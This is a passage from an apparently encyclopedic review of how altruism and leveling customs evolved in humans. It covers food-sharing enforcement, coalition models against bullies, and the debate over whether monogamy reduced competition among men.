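Ispolatov and colleagues address a harder case than the 2003 simulation, in which altruism helps a group defeat its rivals. Their model does not include sharing or migration, and their results do not show whether the cycle of rising and decaying customs would continue if groups fought only their neighbors.

### Perfect compliance and cheap sharing

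Bowles and colleagues assume that everyone in the simulation obeys the sharing rule, and they do not model the punishments that might enforce it. Even a little cheating would matter a great deal. Suppose a group in which half the members are altruists pools half of all payoffs, which reduces the gap between altruists and non-altruists from 1 unit to 0.5. If each non-altruist hides a tenth of its payoff, about 1.1 units, it keeps roughly 0.55 units that would otherwise have gone into the pool. The gap is then slightly more than 1, so sharing no longer protects altruists.

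Cheating has such a large effect because the rule applies to a person's whole payoff of 10 units or more, while an altruist gives up only 1. If altruists and non-altruists cheat equally, the problem is much smaller, because the group just has a lower sharing rate. The simulation is therefore most doubtful if people who refuse to help are also more likely to hide food.

In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (2024), the tendency to follow norms is a genetic trait. Most versions of the model start with self-interested people who are hard to socialize, and groups reproduce in proportion to how much their members cooperate over 40 rounds. This lets researchers study obedience instead of assuming it is perfect, although the norm is cooperation rather than the equal division of payoffs.

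The assumed cost of sharing is small. Pooling everything lowers each member's payoff by 0.5 units, about 5 percent of a typical payoff, and the first step from 0 to 0.1 lowers it by only 0.005 units, so a group can begin to share at almost no risk. Bowles and colleagues chose the formula so that the cost would rise at an increasing rate with the amount shared, but they did not base its size on evidence about how sharing affects work. If the cost were ten times as large, extensive sharing could hardly spread, because pooling half of all payoffs would take 1.25 units from each member, while replacing every non-altruist with an altruist would add only 1 unit.

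*A Cooperative Species* (2011) made this joint evolution of customs and altruism part of a larger account of human cooperation. In *Warriors, Levelers, and the Role of Conflict in Human Social Evolution*, Bowles (2012) wrote that without leveling, simulations produce a self-interested species unless they use implausible parameter values. This holds for the 2003 simulation, in which altruism was costly, but it is too strong as a general claim, because in his 2009 calculation less costly altruism could spread without leveling.

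### Long periods of peace

In another run, Bowles and colleagues let the probability of a contest vary around its average of 0.25. Altruists were common when conflict was frequent, and their numbers fell sharply during three periods of relative peace. Past conflict also affected their numbers. After one surge of conflict, altruists remained common for hundreds of generations while contests became rarer. Their numbers collapsed only when the probability stayed below 0.2 for some time.

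Bowles later estimated the frequency of contests at one in seven, or 0.14, in 2006 and at 0.28 in 2009. Only the 2009 estimate is above 0.2. At the 2006 rate, altruism that reduced a person's offspring as much as it did in the simulation would probably not have lasted. The result therefore depends on uncertain estimates of prehistoric war and on whether a typical altruistic act reduces a person's offspring by as much as a tenth.

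With altruists at this disadvantage, complete peace would eliminate altruism fairly quickly. Without either custom, altruists would fall from 90 to 10 percent of the population in about 43 generations, or 1,100 years. With selection reduced to 0.055, this would take about 80 generations, or 2,000 years. The cause differs from that of the collapse in the cycle described above. In the program, sharing puts groups at a disadvantage only when they compete, so in peacetime nothing selects against sharing and its level changes at random. Altruists decline because no victories make up for their losses within groups.

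In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2025), contests between pairs of groups appear to sustain cooperation only above a minimum strength, as competition did in the earlier model by Cooney and colleagues. Numerical simulations support this threshold, but the paper does not prove it.

Climate shocks can also serve as contests, so Bowles accepts that altruism and leveling could have evolved without war, though he doubts they did. Long periods without fighting may have been unusual. Bowles and colleagues cite a survey of foragers who did no herding or farming, in which 64 percent of groups had war at least once every two years. Even among groups that neither had horses nor depended on fishing, war was rare in only 12 percent. But the survey covers only recent peoples.

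The 2003 simulation takes the frequency of war as given, but Choi and Bowles let war evolve in *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007). People in their model can be altruistic toward their own group and "parochial," or hostile to outsiders. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) describes the population as moving between two states. In peaceful periods most people are tolerant and not altruistic, and in warlike periods parochial altruists are more common and provoke the conflicts in which they have an advantage. Peace can therefore sustain itself in this model, because it reduces the number of people who would start a war.

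Böhm and colleagues write that most scholars now consider the genetic version of this account implausible. In five studies with 1,121 participants, they tested a cultural version, in which preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations. Participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their own group and an outsider. Among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, those who were more generous to fellow fans spent more on harming the rival group, as did those who favored their own side more strongly.

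However, the two traits did not usually go together. Fans who were more generous to their own side tended to treat the rival side more equally (a correlation of 0.46). Across all five studies, 43 percent of the measurements combined generosity with equal concern for both groups, and 14 percent combined generosity with a mild preference for the person's own group. Evidence that conflict changes these preferences was mixed, although earlier research has found fairly consistently that people exposed to conflict are more generous toward their own group.

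## What makes group members keep sharing

The models so far assume that people obey the sharing rule. Bowles treats the rule as a convention that each member has an interest in following, which makes sense if others punish anyone who breaks it. But someone has to punish the rule-breakers. Suppose a hunter in a camp of 20 hides 10 baskets of meat. A neighbor who confronts him and gets the meat into the common pool gains half a basket, like everyone else in the camp, but risks a quarrel as bad as losing a basket, so each person would rather leave the job to someone else. If all 19 neighbors confronted the hunter together and split the same risk, each would lose about 0.05 baskets and gain 0.5.

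A person who acts alone to enforce sharing therefore looks much like an altruist. This threatens to make the theory circular, because altruism would need leveling to spread and leveling would need altruists to enforce it. But enforcement is not quite altruism as defined here, since moving meat from one person to the rest does not raise the group's average. In Bowles's model, the group benefits only later, when the altruists protected by sharing help it win a contest.

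### Boyd's doubt about origins

Robert Boyd raised a related doubt in a commentary on Bowles's 2006 paper. In Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, he accepts that leveling can explain why human altruism is stable, but says "whether it is sufficient to explain its origin is not yet clear." Boyd suggested that language or culture may have produced leveling first, and that leveling then reduced the disadvantage of cooperating. According to a blog summary by Molly (2006), he also asked whether ancestral groups had the leveling customs of recent foragers.

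It is easier to explain why sharing persists than how it began, because sharing reduces what enforcers lose. In a camp that already shares, the shared pool makes up for part of any food an enforcer loses, while the first person to demand sharing in a camp without it bears the whole loss.

Work by Bowles partly explains why group members keep sharing. His 2003 simulation with Choi and Hopfensitz started without sharing or altruism and produced both, but it assumed that everyone obeyed the sharing rule. In a 2004 model by Bowles and Gintis, enforcing a norm lowers the enforcer's own fitness. Altruists ostracize anyone who violates a norm of altruism, and they compete with cheaters who obey the norm to avoid ostracism but never help to ostracize others. Substantial numbers of altruists still persisted. However, the enforcers in this model are themselves altruists, and by the Price equation,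 a trait that loses ground in every group can last only if groups with more of it do better.

In 2012, Bowles wrote that ancestral foragers almost certainly ganged up on people who tried to dominate or exploit others, but he did not model why anyone would join in.

### Sanctions among foragers

Ethnographers have often described such ganging up. In a 1993 survey quoted in P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality*, Boehm concluded that egalitarian societies appear to lack a hierarchy because followers dominate their leaders. People criticize and ridicule a man who gives orders or boasts. If he persists, they may ignore or shun him, or move away without him. In extreme cases they expel or kill him.

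Mild sanctions make the enforcement problem smaller. Laughing at a boastful hunter takes little effort and carries little risk, and he may give in because he knows worse could follow. Killing him is dangerous, but a group known to be willing to do it will rarely need to. Ethnographers have documented such sanctions but have seldom measured the burden on the people who impose them. Many of these sanctions target people who try to dominate others, and a group that can restrain a bully may still struggle to detect someone who hides food.

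Forager societies also differ in how much they enforce sharing. *The Evolution of Equality* (McCall 2024) places them on a continuum. "Weakly" egalitarian societies have no real political hierarchy and only limited differences in wealth and rank. "Strongly" egalitarian ones add some combination of powerful sharing norms, assertive enforcement, wide networks of reciprocity, and rituals that ease the resulting tensions. A society can therefore be fairly equal without anyone forcing its members to share.

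People seem willing to pay for equality. *Egalitarian motives in humans* describes an experiment in which participants gave up money to reduce or increase others' incomes, even though there was no cooperation to reward or free riding to punish. Participants felt more negative toward top earners when incomes were more unequal, and those who expressed such feelings spent more to cut high incomes and raise low ones. An egalitarian motive could explain why modern people enforce sharing, but the motive itself still needs an evolutionary explanation.

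### When it pays to stop a bully

Group members may keep sharing because bystanders gain by preventing thefts from others. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), the mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets models a group whose members differ in strength. Each member finds the same number of valuable items, such as pieces of food, and each time another member (the bully) may try to take the item. If only one of the two is willing to fight, that person gets it. If neither is, the owner keeps it. If both are, they fight, and the stronger is more likely to win. The fight harms both of them, but the loser more.

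In the model, genes determine how large a difference in strength makes a person back down, with separate thresholds for owners and bullies. If fights are very harmful, weak owners evolve to give up without fighting, and strong members get far more than their share.

Members then compete to reproduce. If R_i is the total that member i has accumulated, that member's share of the group's offspring is

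w_i = R_i^m / Σ R_j^m

This is a contest function, and the exponent m measures how decisive wealth is. Doubling wealth doubles the number of offspring if m is 1 and quadruples it if m is 2.

Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?* gives an example from Gavrilets with m = 2. Three people have one unit each and so have equal shares of the offspring. If one of them takes another's unit, their holdings become 2, 0 and 1, and their shares become 80, 0 and 20 percent. The bystander still has one unit, but the bystander's share falls from 33 to 20 percent because the bully is now a much stronger competitor. The bystander would benefit from giving up as much as 0.29 units to prevent the theft.

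A bystander has less to gain from preventing a theft in larger groups. If ten people start with one unit each, preventing the theft is worth at most 0.10 units to a bystander when m is 2, or 0.21 when m is 4. When m is 1, the theft does not affect bystanders.

Helping can spread within a group even though bystanders who stay out of the fight benefit without giving anything up. Suppose one member of the group of three always helps victims, loses 0.1 units each time, and always succeeds. As the bystander, this member ends up with 0.9 units while the other two have 1 each, and gets 29 percent of the offspring. The helper gets 80 percent as the bully and nothing as the victim, because nobody else helps. If each role is equally likely, the average is 36 percent, which is more than an equal share. The helper's genes therefore spread and those of people who let bullies win decline, even without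 competition between groups.

However, the helper must have a good chance of winning. In the model, two partners have a combined strength of 2^α times their average strength. If α is 1, their strengths simply add up. If α is 3, two equally strong partners are together eight times as strong as either one alone. In simulations with 200 groups of ten, Gavrilets found that helping evolved only if α was about 3 or more. The penalty for losing a fight was two to eight times the value of the item, so a helper needed a very high chance of winning. It is unknown whether two early humans were ever this effective against one.

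Where helping evolved, bullying fell sharply but did not disappear, and offspring became more evenly distributed. The effect was larger in small groups, in groups with steep hierarchies, and when people could judge each other's strength accurately.

The model has only one bystander at each conflict, so it leaves out the part of the enforcement problem where bystanders wait for somebody else to step in. Gavrilets expects additional helpers to strengthen the effect, which is plausible because larger coalitions win more easily. But each bystander also has more reason to stay out of a conflict when more people are watching.

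The helpers in this model also defend ownership rather than enforce sharing. Protecting owners from thieves makes holdings more equal because everyone initially finds the same amount. If one hunter found twice as much as the others, it would preserve his advantage. Gavrilets points out that each person does best with as much as possible for themselves and equal holdings for everyone else. This gives each person a reason to want a rule that makes others share, but the model has no such rule.

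### Alliances that grow from experience

Larger coalitions can form even if nobody calculates what they have to gain. In an earlier model, from *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008), each group member has an "affinity" toward every other member, which starts at zero. Two random members come into conflict, and each of the others notices with probability 0.5. A member who notices may help one side, with a probability that depends on affinity and starts at 0.05. After the conflict, affinity rises among people who fought on the same side, especially the winners, and falls between opponents. All affinities fade over time.

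A coalition's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Three people, each of strength 3, have a coalition strength of 27. Against one person of strength 10, they win 73 percent of the time. If a coalition's strength were the sum of its members' strengths, they would win 47 percent of the time.

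Small increases in group size, awareness of conflicts or memory can suddenly take a group from no alliances to at least one whose members always support each other. At the start, an average conflict attracts about 0.4 helpers in a group of ten and 0.9 in a group of twenty. With enough helpers, allies win together and trust each other more before their affinity fades. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that growing human intelligence could have pushed groups past the point where alliances form.

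But alliances alone do not make a group equal. Members of the same alliance have similar success, whatever their strength, but success can still differ greatly between alliances. Equality requires that people inherit social ties from their parents or a role model. Members of a large alliance win more often and have more children or followers, who join the same alliance, so within several generations one alliance can include the whole group.

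This equality may not last. In some simulations, the alliance broke up soon after it had absorbed the last outsider, because its members could then fight only each other. The alliance tended to be stable when the average affinity was more than about three times its standard deviation. Gavrilets and colleagues also suggest that equality becomes unstable if a few people control weapons, food or information, because the size of each side then matters less in a conflict.

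The members of an alliance help each other because past fights have made them friends, and on average they benefit. But they do not weigh the risk of each fight, so the model cannot show whether a person who was protected by the alliance but avoided its fights would do better. The leveling is enforced because a strong person who picks a fight faces a coalition. This leveling again applies to the spoils of conflict, but a hunter in the alliance is not obliged to share his meat.

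### Gossip against a dominant man

Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, attribute the change to language. They model 15 men who want to dominate and resent being dominated. Each has a score that combines these two traits and varies with age, peaking at 25. Men can form coalitions by gossiping about those above them. The score of a coalition of N men is

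γ × (sum of members' scores) / (1 + (N/150)²)

where γ measures how well gossip holds a coalition together. The denominator reflects the difficulty of keeping up with many people. A man joins only if his membership raises the coalition's score and the coalition outranks him alone.

For 15 men, the denominator is 1.01, so a coalition of everyone defeats the top man if γ is slightly larger than his share of the total score. In a typical simulation, one man always dominated when γ was below 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.35, the group alternated between a dominant man and a coalition of everyone, depending on whether an especially domineering man was in his prime. Above 0.35, the coalition always ruled. This sudden change largely follows from the formula. The result shows that selfish men could become equal if gossip were effective enough, but it doesn't establish that gossip ever was that effective.

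Calmettes and Weiss also added free riders, which raised the threshold only from 0.15 to 0.18. They gave each potential coalition a random score for how fully its members contributed, and the group kept trying combinations until no further change improved anyone's position. The final coalition always had a score above 0.95. But the score applies to the coalition as a whole, so no individual can gain by leaving the fighting to others. The result shows that a group does well if it happens to form a reliable coalition, but not why its members would stay reliable.

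Weapons could help a coalition by making strength less important, but Calmettes and Weiss argue that groups had to become egalitarian before they could safely use them. In their model, a group of 30 with a dominant male died out within 90 years when attacks became 200 times as deadly. This result assumes that members would keep attacking each other just as often after seeing how deadly the attacks had become. If fear of weapons made them more cautious, weapons and equality could have developed together.

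Every model in which the weak unite against the strong faces a more basic objection. Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) note in *Avoiding the bullies* that a coalition needs coordination, which itself depends on stable cooperation. They model people who can avoid bullies by choosing their partners, without fighting.

*Gains to cooperation drive the evolution of egalitarianism* (2021) describes another sanction that requires little sacrifice from those who impose it. People compete for a resource, aggressively or peacefully, and can also cooperate. "Levellers" refuse to cooperate with anyone who competes aggressively. If aggression brings a person 4 extra baskets but loses him help worth 6, he is better off being peaceful. A leveller who refuses to help loses a possible partner but saves the effort of helping. The strategy can be stable if cooperation brings large gains compared with aggression.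 This condition probably fits people who hunt large animals together better than people who mostly gather food alone.

### Sharing food without a coalition

Anthropologists have also proposed reasons for sharing food that do not depend on group punishment, and one is insurance. A hunter who succeeds on one day in ten has no fresh meat on 90 percent of days. If ten such hunters pool their kills and their luck is independent, they go without on only 35 percent of days. Meat is also worth more to a hungry family than to one that has just eaten, so everyone can gain from sharing over time.

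On the day of a kill, the successful hunter might do better by keeping the meat. Reciprocity can solve this problem if people give less to those who did not share with them. But if people get back only as much as they give, sharing does not narrow the gap between altruists and their neighbors. Equal shares regardless of contribution would narrow it, but then people need a reason to keep supporting neighbors who contribute less.

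Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed another explanation, tolerated theft. A hunter with a large carcass gains little from his twentieth portion, while a hungry neighbor would gain a lot and will fight harder for it. The hunter gives it up because defending it is not worth the trouble. Gavrilets and colleagues similarly mention that food sharing may have begun as a way to avoid harassment such as begging. People enforce this kind of sharing by making threats to get food for themselves, so no one has to punish on behalf of the group. Because the neighbor's portion depends on hunger and not on past contributions, tolerated theft could reduce the altruist's disadvantage considerably.

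Hunters may also share to advertise their skill. A man who gives away a large animal might gain allies or a better marriage, and so benefit from sharing even if no one enforces it. In that case, a man who stays behind to guard the camp gets a meal, but the sharing does not raise his lower standing.

These explanations can all be partly right. The blog post *Are Humans Egalitarian?* argues that reducing inequality was not the main motive for practices such as sharing and risk-pooling, and that each practice reduces only a few kinds of inequality. The leveling models depend less on the motive than on whether the practice reduces the particular loss that altruists suffer.

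### Can selfish leveling help altruists?

Only the explanations in which altruists do the enforcing require competition between groups. A bystander who stops a bully, an alliance that shares its winnings, a hunter who wants insurance and a neighbor who demands meat can all benefit within a single group. Leveling could therefore have arisen first for selfish reasons, with group competition favoring altruism later. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest this order, as do Calmettes and Weiss, though neither model includes the later spread of altruism. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm suggests that coalitions against dominant individuals may go back to an African ape that lived 5 to 7 million years ago, which would leave plenty of time for altruism to spread after leveling began.

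In Bowles's condition for altruism to spread, the altruist's remaining loss is (1 − t)c, regardless of why people share. At the same t, a sharing rule protects altruists equally well whether selfish people or altruists enforce it. But the coalition models mostly explain why the strong cannot rob the weak, and preventing robbery does little by itself to raise t. Suppose altruists bring home 8 baskets and others 10, and strong people take 3 baskets from weak ones. If altruists are strong as often as anyone else, they average 8 baskets and the others 10, with or without the robbery. Stopping it makes the camp more equal, but altruists still average 2 baskets less than the others.

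Stopping the robbery can slightly hurt altruists. If half of each type gain 3 baskets of food and half lose 3, and a person's number of offspring is proportional to the square of their food (m = 2), altruists have 67 percent as many offspring as non-altruists with the robbery and 64 percent without it. Protection from robbery helps altruists only if altruism makes people easier to rob, for example because guarding the camp leaves them tired or injured.

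To protect altruists more generally, a coalition would also have to make people pool what they bring home. Selfish people have a reason to support pooling if they bring home less than the camp's average. If 80 percent of a camp are altruists with 8 baskets each and the rest have 10, the average is 8.4, so the majority gains from pooling. If only 20 percent are altruists, the average is 9.6 and the majority loses. A majority acting in its own interest would therefore defend sharing once altruists were common but oppose it while they were rare, which fits Boyd's distinction between stability and origin.

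Differences in skill or luck could solve this problem. Suppose one excellent hunter brings home 19 baskets and each of nine others brings home about 9, for an average of 10. The nine gain from pooling even if none of them is an altruist, and together they could probably make the excellent hunter comply. If one of the nine later becomes an altruist and brings home less, the pool covers part of that loss too. Hunting large game may therefore have especially favored leveling, because success is uneven and a carcass is hard to hide.

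## Monogamy as a leveling institution

Bowles listed monogamy among leveling practices but used only food sharing in his calculations. A limit of one spouse affects reproduction more directly than sharing food does. It also levels differently, because a limit on wives cuts off the top of the distribution and leaves other differences unchanged, whereas pooling at rate t shrinks every gap by the same fraction.

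### Ten men under two marriage rules

Suppose a village has ten men and ten women. Under polygyny, a system in which a man can have several wives at once, the richest man has three wives, the second richest has two, the next five have one each and the poorest three have none. The average is one wife per man, and the variance is (4 + 1 + 3)/10, or 0.8. Under monogamy, every man has one wife and the variance is 0.

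Under monogamy, men still differ in how many children they have, because some couples have more than others. If women have four children on average, with a variance of 4, regardless of whom they marry, the variance in children per man is also 4. Under polygyny, if the variance in wives per man is 0.8, the variance in children per man is 4 + 4² × 0.8, or 16.8.

If the polygynous village instead pooled half of everything that goes into raising children, every gap between men's numbers of children would halve and the variance would fall to a quarter, or 4.2. This would leave about as much inequality among men as monogamy does, but it would also reduce the loss an altruist bears. Suppose altruism uses up some of a man's food, so that his wife raises 3.8 children instead of 4. Pooling half would reduce that loss from 0.2 children to 0.1, while monogamy would not change it.

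Monogamy protects an altruist's number of children better than pooling does if altruism makes him poorer and moves him one place down the ranking. Under polygyny, he would lose a wife in three of the nine possible one-place falls, or a third of a wife on average. Pooling would halve the effect of this loss on his number of children, and monogamy would remove it.

Monogamy does little to offset the deaths of altruists in battle. Suppose a group has ten women and ten men, five of the men are altruists, and two of the altruists are killed before marrying. Altruists then make up three of the eight surviving men. They will father about three-eighths of the next generation whether the survivors have one wife each or also marry the two remaining women. A limit on wives would protect the altruists' share only if men who stayed home would otherwise have married more than their share of those two women.

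### From fewer bachelors to stronger states

Alexander, quoted in *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage*, expected a rule against polygyny to make men less competitive and more likely to cooperate. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) developed this idea into a causal argument about large societies.

About 85 percent of societies in the anthropological record have allowed polygyny. Some of the others have what researchers call ecologically imposed monogamy. These are small societies in harsh environments, where men differ too little in wealth or status for women to want to become second wives. The rest include some of the largest and most successful ancient states, where rich men could have supported many wives but law or custom prevented it. This socially imposed monogamy is harder to explain, because the men with most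 to lose from the rule often made the laws. In the village of ten, three men would gain a wife from monogamy and two would lose wives, so a coalition like those that restrain dominant males might impose it. In an empire, the men who would lose wives might include the ruler and his general, who would be harder for a coalition to restrain.

Henrich and colleagues propose that monogamy, by which they mean a package of norms that also covers divorce and inheritance, spread because it helped societies compete with one another. Monogamy leaves fewer men unmarried, which reduces crime and rivalry and makes trade safer. Rich men who cannot seek more wives invest in their children and businesses instead. Societies with monogamy then become more prosperous and stable, and other societies copy them or are outcompeted.

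Henrich and colleagues compare how unequal reproduction is among men and among women to show that monogamy reduces competition between men. They divide the men's inequality by the women's, so a ratio of 1 means that reproduction is equally unequal in both sexes. In Mormon communities in the United States, the ratio fell from 2.4 in 1830 to 1.17 late in the century, as the government suppressed polygyny. The ratio roughly halved, but they describe a more than eightfold drop in competition because they measure how far the ratio exceeds 1. Much else changed on the frontier in those decades, so they also compare 18 societies. The ratio was above 2 among the Yanomamö, the Dogon of Mali and Arabs in Chad, all of whom practice polygyny, compared with 1.25 among contemporary Americans and 0.81 in historical Finland.

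A thought experiment with 20 men and 20 women shows how polygyny leaves some men unmarried. Twelve men marry, five of them take a second wife, two of those take a third and one takes a fourth. More than half the marriages are monogamous, yet eight men, or 40 percent, have no wife. Henrich and colleagues examined real populations using data on 157 countries, with polygyny scored from 0 to 3. After adjustment for income, inequality and other differences, going from 0 to 3 increased the pool of unmarried men by 13 to 27 percent. They warn that the polygyny scores are crude and the inequality data incomplete.

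The evidence that marriage reduces crime is stronger because some studies followed the same men over time. One study tracked boys from a Massachusetts reform school from age 17 to 70 and found that they were 35 percent less likely to commit a crime while married than while unmarried, and half as likely to commit a property or violent crime. Among Nebraska inmates, living with a wife also roughly halved the probability of committing a crime, but living with a girlfriend did not reduce it.

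Studies of sex ratios suggest that these effects add up across a population. In China, a 0.01 increase in the ratio of men to women raised property and violent crime by about 3 percent. Provinces introduced the one-child policy at different times for reasons unrelated to crime, which allowed researchers to separate cause from effect. In India, after adjustment for other factors, the murder rate was twice as high at 1.12 men per woman as at 0.97. But neither study measured polygyny, so the findings support the argument only if polygyny creates a similar surplus of bachelors.

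Henrich and colleagues have no direct evidence on fathers' investment in children, so they rely on how children fare. In 22 African countries, children in polygynous families were 24 percent more likely to die than children in monogamous ones. In 90 nineteenth-century Mormon households, 6.9 children per wife survived to age 15 for poor men, compared with 5.5 for rich men. The gap was nearly as large between poor and rich men with only one or two wives, which may mean that rich men were spending their resources on courting another. An economic model by Michèle Tertilt, fitted to highly polygynous countries, predicts that enforcing monogamy would lower fertility and substantially raise savings and income per person, since men could no longer invest in acquiring wives or selling daughters.

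The last step in the argument, that these benefits help a society compete against others, has the least support. Henrich and colleagues point out that Japan banned polygyny in 1880, China in 1953, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963, as they sought to emulate the West. This is consistent with less successful groups copying more successful ones. But these countries copied much else from the West, and the dates cannot show that monogamy had made Western countries rich or powerful.

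Henrich and colleagues expect monogamy to give groups an advantage only among complex societies with commerce, standing armies and skilled trades. Where groups compete by constant raiding, they suggest that polygynous groups may have the advantage instead, because polygyny creates many young men willing to take risks for wealth and wives. Among the Kuria of Tanzania, for instance, a young man needs cattle to marry, and his sisters' marriages would bring cattle in. Young men without sisters are more likely to raid for cattle.

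### Does polygyny leave men without wives?

The 40 percent figure depends on equal numbers of men and women being available to marry. *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* (Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato, 2025) shows that the numbers are often unequal. If 40 men and 50 women want to marry, ten of the men can have two wives each and the other 30 can still have one.

Such a surplus of women can arise even if no more girls than boys are born, because husbands are usually older than their wives and younger generations are larger in a growing population. If the population grows by 2 percent a year and men marry women ten years younger, the women come from a birth year with about 22 percent more people. Men also tend to die younger than women. Gaddy and colleagues used these factors to calculate what share of men could have an average of 2.5 wives while leaving enough women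 for every other man their age to marry. With no growth, no age gap, and life expectancies of 45 for men and 50 for women, only 0.7 percent of 25-year-old men could. With 2 percent growth, a ten-year age gap, and life expectancies of 30 and 38, 52 percent of 45-year-old men could.

They then examined 84 million records from 74 censuses in 30 countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. Within each census, they asked whether regions with more polygyny had more men in their twenties who had never married. They clearly did in 6 censuses, while the opposite was true in 34. In the 1880 United States census, counties with Mormon polygyny had proportionally fewer unmarried men in their twenties than other counties in the West, Midwest and Northeast, though more than counties in the South. Reproduction among Mormon men could therefore be very unequal without unusually many young bachelors.

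Polygyny could make it harder for men to marry even if it is associated with fewer unmarried men. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that people in polygynous communities value marriage and children more, which raises marriage rates by more than polygyny lowers them. If so, banning polygyny without changing those values might still reduce the number of unmarried men.

Deng (2026), in *Polygyny's marriage squeeze is real but temporary*, reanalyzed much of the same data using the number of wives per husband. This measure distinguishes a man with two wives from one with five, and it includes wives who live in separate dwellings. Most associations between polygyny and bachelorhood were now positive, especially after adjustment for education, population density and the sex ratio. The effect was largest for men aged 20 to 24 and close to zero for men in their forties. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2026),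 in *Reply to Deng*, object that polygyny may itself affect education and migration, so adjusting for education and the sex ratio could distort the result. They also doubt that men who expect to marry between 25 and 30 will turn to violence while they wait.

Neither side thinks that polygyny usually leaves large numbers of men unmarried for life. This weakens the claim that monogamy levels reproduction more than it weakens the claim that monogamy reduces crime. A young man who waits five years for a wife may commit crimes in the meantime, but he can still have many children.

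### Men's reproduction under different marriage rules

If three more women moved to the polygynous village and married the three bachelors, the two richest men would still have three and two wives. But the variance in wives per man, divided by the squared mean to make the two cases comparable, would fall from 0.8 to 0.24. We can therefore infer little about how unequal men's reproduction will be from the fact that a society allows polygyny.

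Field data show the same weak connection. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, by a team that includes Bowles and Gavrilets, draws on records of 80,223 people in 90 societies. It measures reproductive skew, or how unequally offspring are distributed within each sex, with an index that corrects for age and sample size. Of these societies, 43 require monogamy, 33 allow polygyny but rarely practice it, and 14 practice it widely. Male skew was not significantly lower in the societies that require monogamy.

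Men's reproduction was more unequal than women's in all three kinds of society, and the gap was larger where polygyny was common. Women contributed at least as much as men to this difference in the gap, because reproduction among women was somewhat more unequal under monogamy. A woman who cannot become a rich man's second wife may have to marry a poor man, and may raise fewer children as a result. The leveling argument covers only men, so it omits this effect.

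Male skew may differ so little for several reasons. In many societies that allow polygyny, either few men ever have a second wife or most eventually do, and neither pattern makes lifetime reproduction very unequal. Under monogamy, a rich man can still have more surviving children than a poor one if land or cattle matter for raising them. Sex outside marriage may also even out reproduction, as among the Himba of southern Africa, where many married women openly have other partners.

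Sorting societies into three kinds may also hide a real effect. In the 19 populations with data on the percentage of women who shared a husband, male skew rose with that percentage. Very intense polygyny probably makes men's reproduction more unequal, so a rule that ended it would level reproduction, but the rule would do little in a society where polygyny was already rare.

Polygyny is usually rare among foragers. On average, about 14 percent of married forager men have more than one wife. *Are We Monogamous?* reports that among the Savanna Pumé, hunter-gatherers in South America, 11 percent of men are polygynously married at some point in their lives. Even in societies where polygyny is common, male reproductive skew is far lower than in other polygynous mammals. Something other than a legal limit on polygyny must therefore have reduced reproductive inequality among human males.

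Weapons are one possible explanation. *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans* (Grueter, Chapais and Zinner 2012) discusses Chapais's hypothesis that human ancestors first lived in units of one male and several females within a larger group. Once males had weapons, even a weak rival could kill a strong one, so keeping several mates became too dangerous for most males. In this account, leveling results from each male's fear of injury, without any rule or group punishment. Another hypothesis is that couples formed because males provided food for their mates and young. The comparison with other mammals fits this explanation fairly well, since a man whose children depend on his food gains less from a second family. But the comparison cannot rule out weapons, because humans differ from other mammals in both their weapons and how much food males provide.

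### Land, disease and the care of children

*Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* notes that polygyny became less common as societies moved to farming on scarce land. This kind of farming made wealth more unequal, which should have let rich men attract more wives. Explanations based on what individuals gain also have to account for this paradox.

Inheritance is one possible reason that rich men would accept, or even prefer, a rule of monogamy. Suppose a farmer has 12 hectares and a son needs at least 5 to support a family. If the farmer has one wife and two sons, he can leave each son 6 hectares. If he has two wives and four sons, each gets only 3, which is not enough. He may therefore have more grandchildren if he marries once. Laura Fortunato and Marco Archetti developed a similar model in 2010, in which monogamy can benefit a man when dividing his estate reduces its value and he can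 be confident that his wife's children are his own.

Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda (2026) tested this explanation against the one based on group competition, using data on nearly 200 societies from foragers to ancient states. Their statistical models accounted for customs that related societies may share through common ancestry. Monogamy was closely linked to private ownership of farmland and to conditions that make land scarce, according to the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy evolved because of competition over inherited wealth, not to stabilize societies*. Evidence that it reduced violence or increased cooperation in complex societies was weak and inconsistent. Duda adds in the university's *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability* that monogamy emerged repeatedly outside the Indo-European cultural sphere.

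Other models explain monogamy through child care and disease. Francesconi, Ghiglino and Perry (2016), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Monogamy*, start from the fact that human parents raise several children of different ages at once. In their model, when fathers' help is important and paternity is uncertain, more children survive under lifelong monogamy than under polygyny or a series of marriages. This could explain why couples stay together, but it explains less well why a society would punish a man for taking a second wife.

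Bauch and McElreath (2016), in *Disease Dynamics And Costly Punishment Can Foster Socially Imposed Monogamy*, model the punishment of polygyny directly. In their simulation, sexually transmitted infections die out in small groups, and polygyny prevails. In larger groups the infections persist and reduce fertility, especially among polygynists and their partners. People who punish polygyny do so at some loss to themselves, but they lower their own risk of infection, and their groups outcompete others. Monogamy gives these groups an advantage by protecting fertility, whether or not it reduces rivalry between men.

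Land and group competition could both have played a part. Families might have adopted monogamy to keep estates together, and their societies might then have outcompeted others. But Henrich and colleagues' account depends on monogamy making societies more peaceful or productive, and the comparison of nearly 200 societies gives little support for that. Group competition is therefore a weak explanation for why monogamy arose. It more plausibly explains the bans of the last 150 years, if copying powerful countries counts as group competition, but the copying would have happened even if monogamy had contributed nothing to those countries' power.

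### Would monogamy protect altruists?

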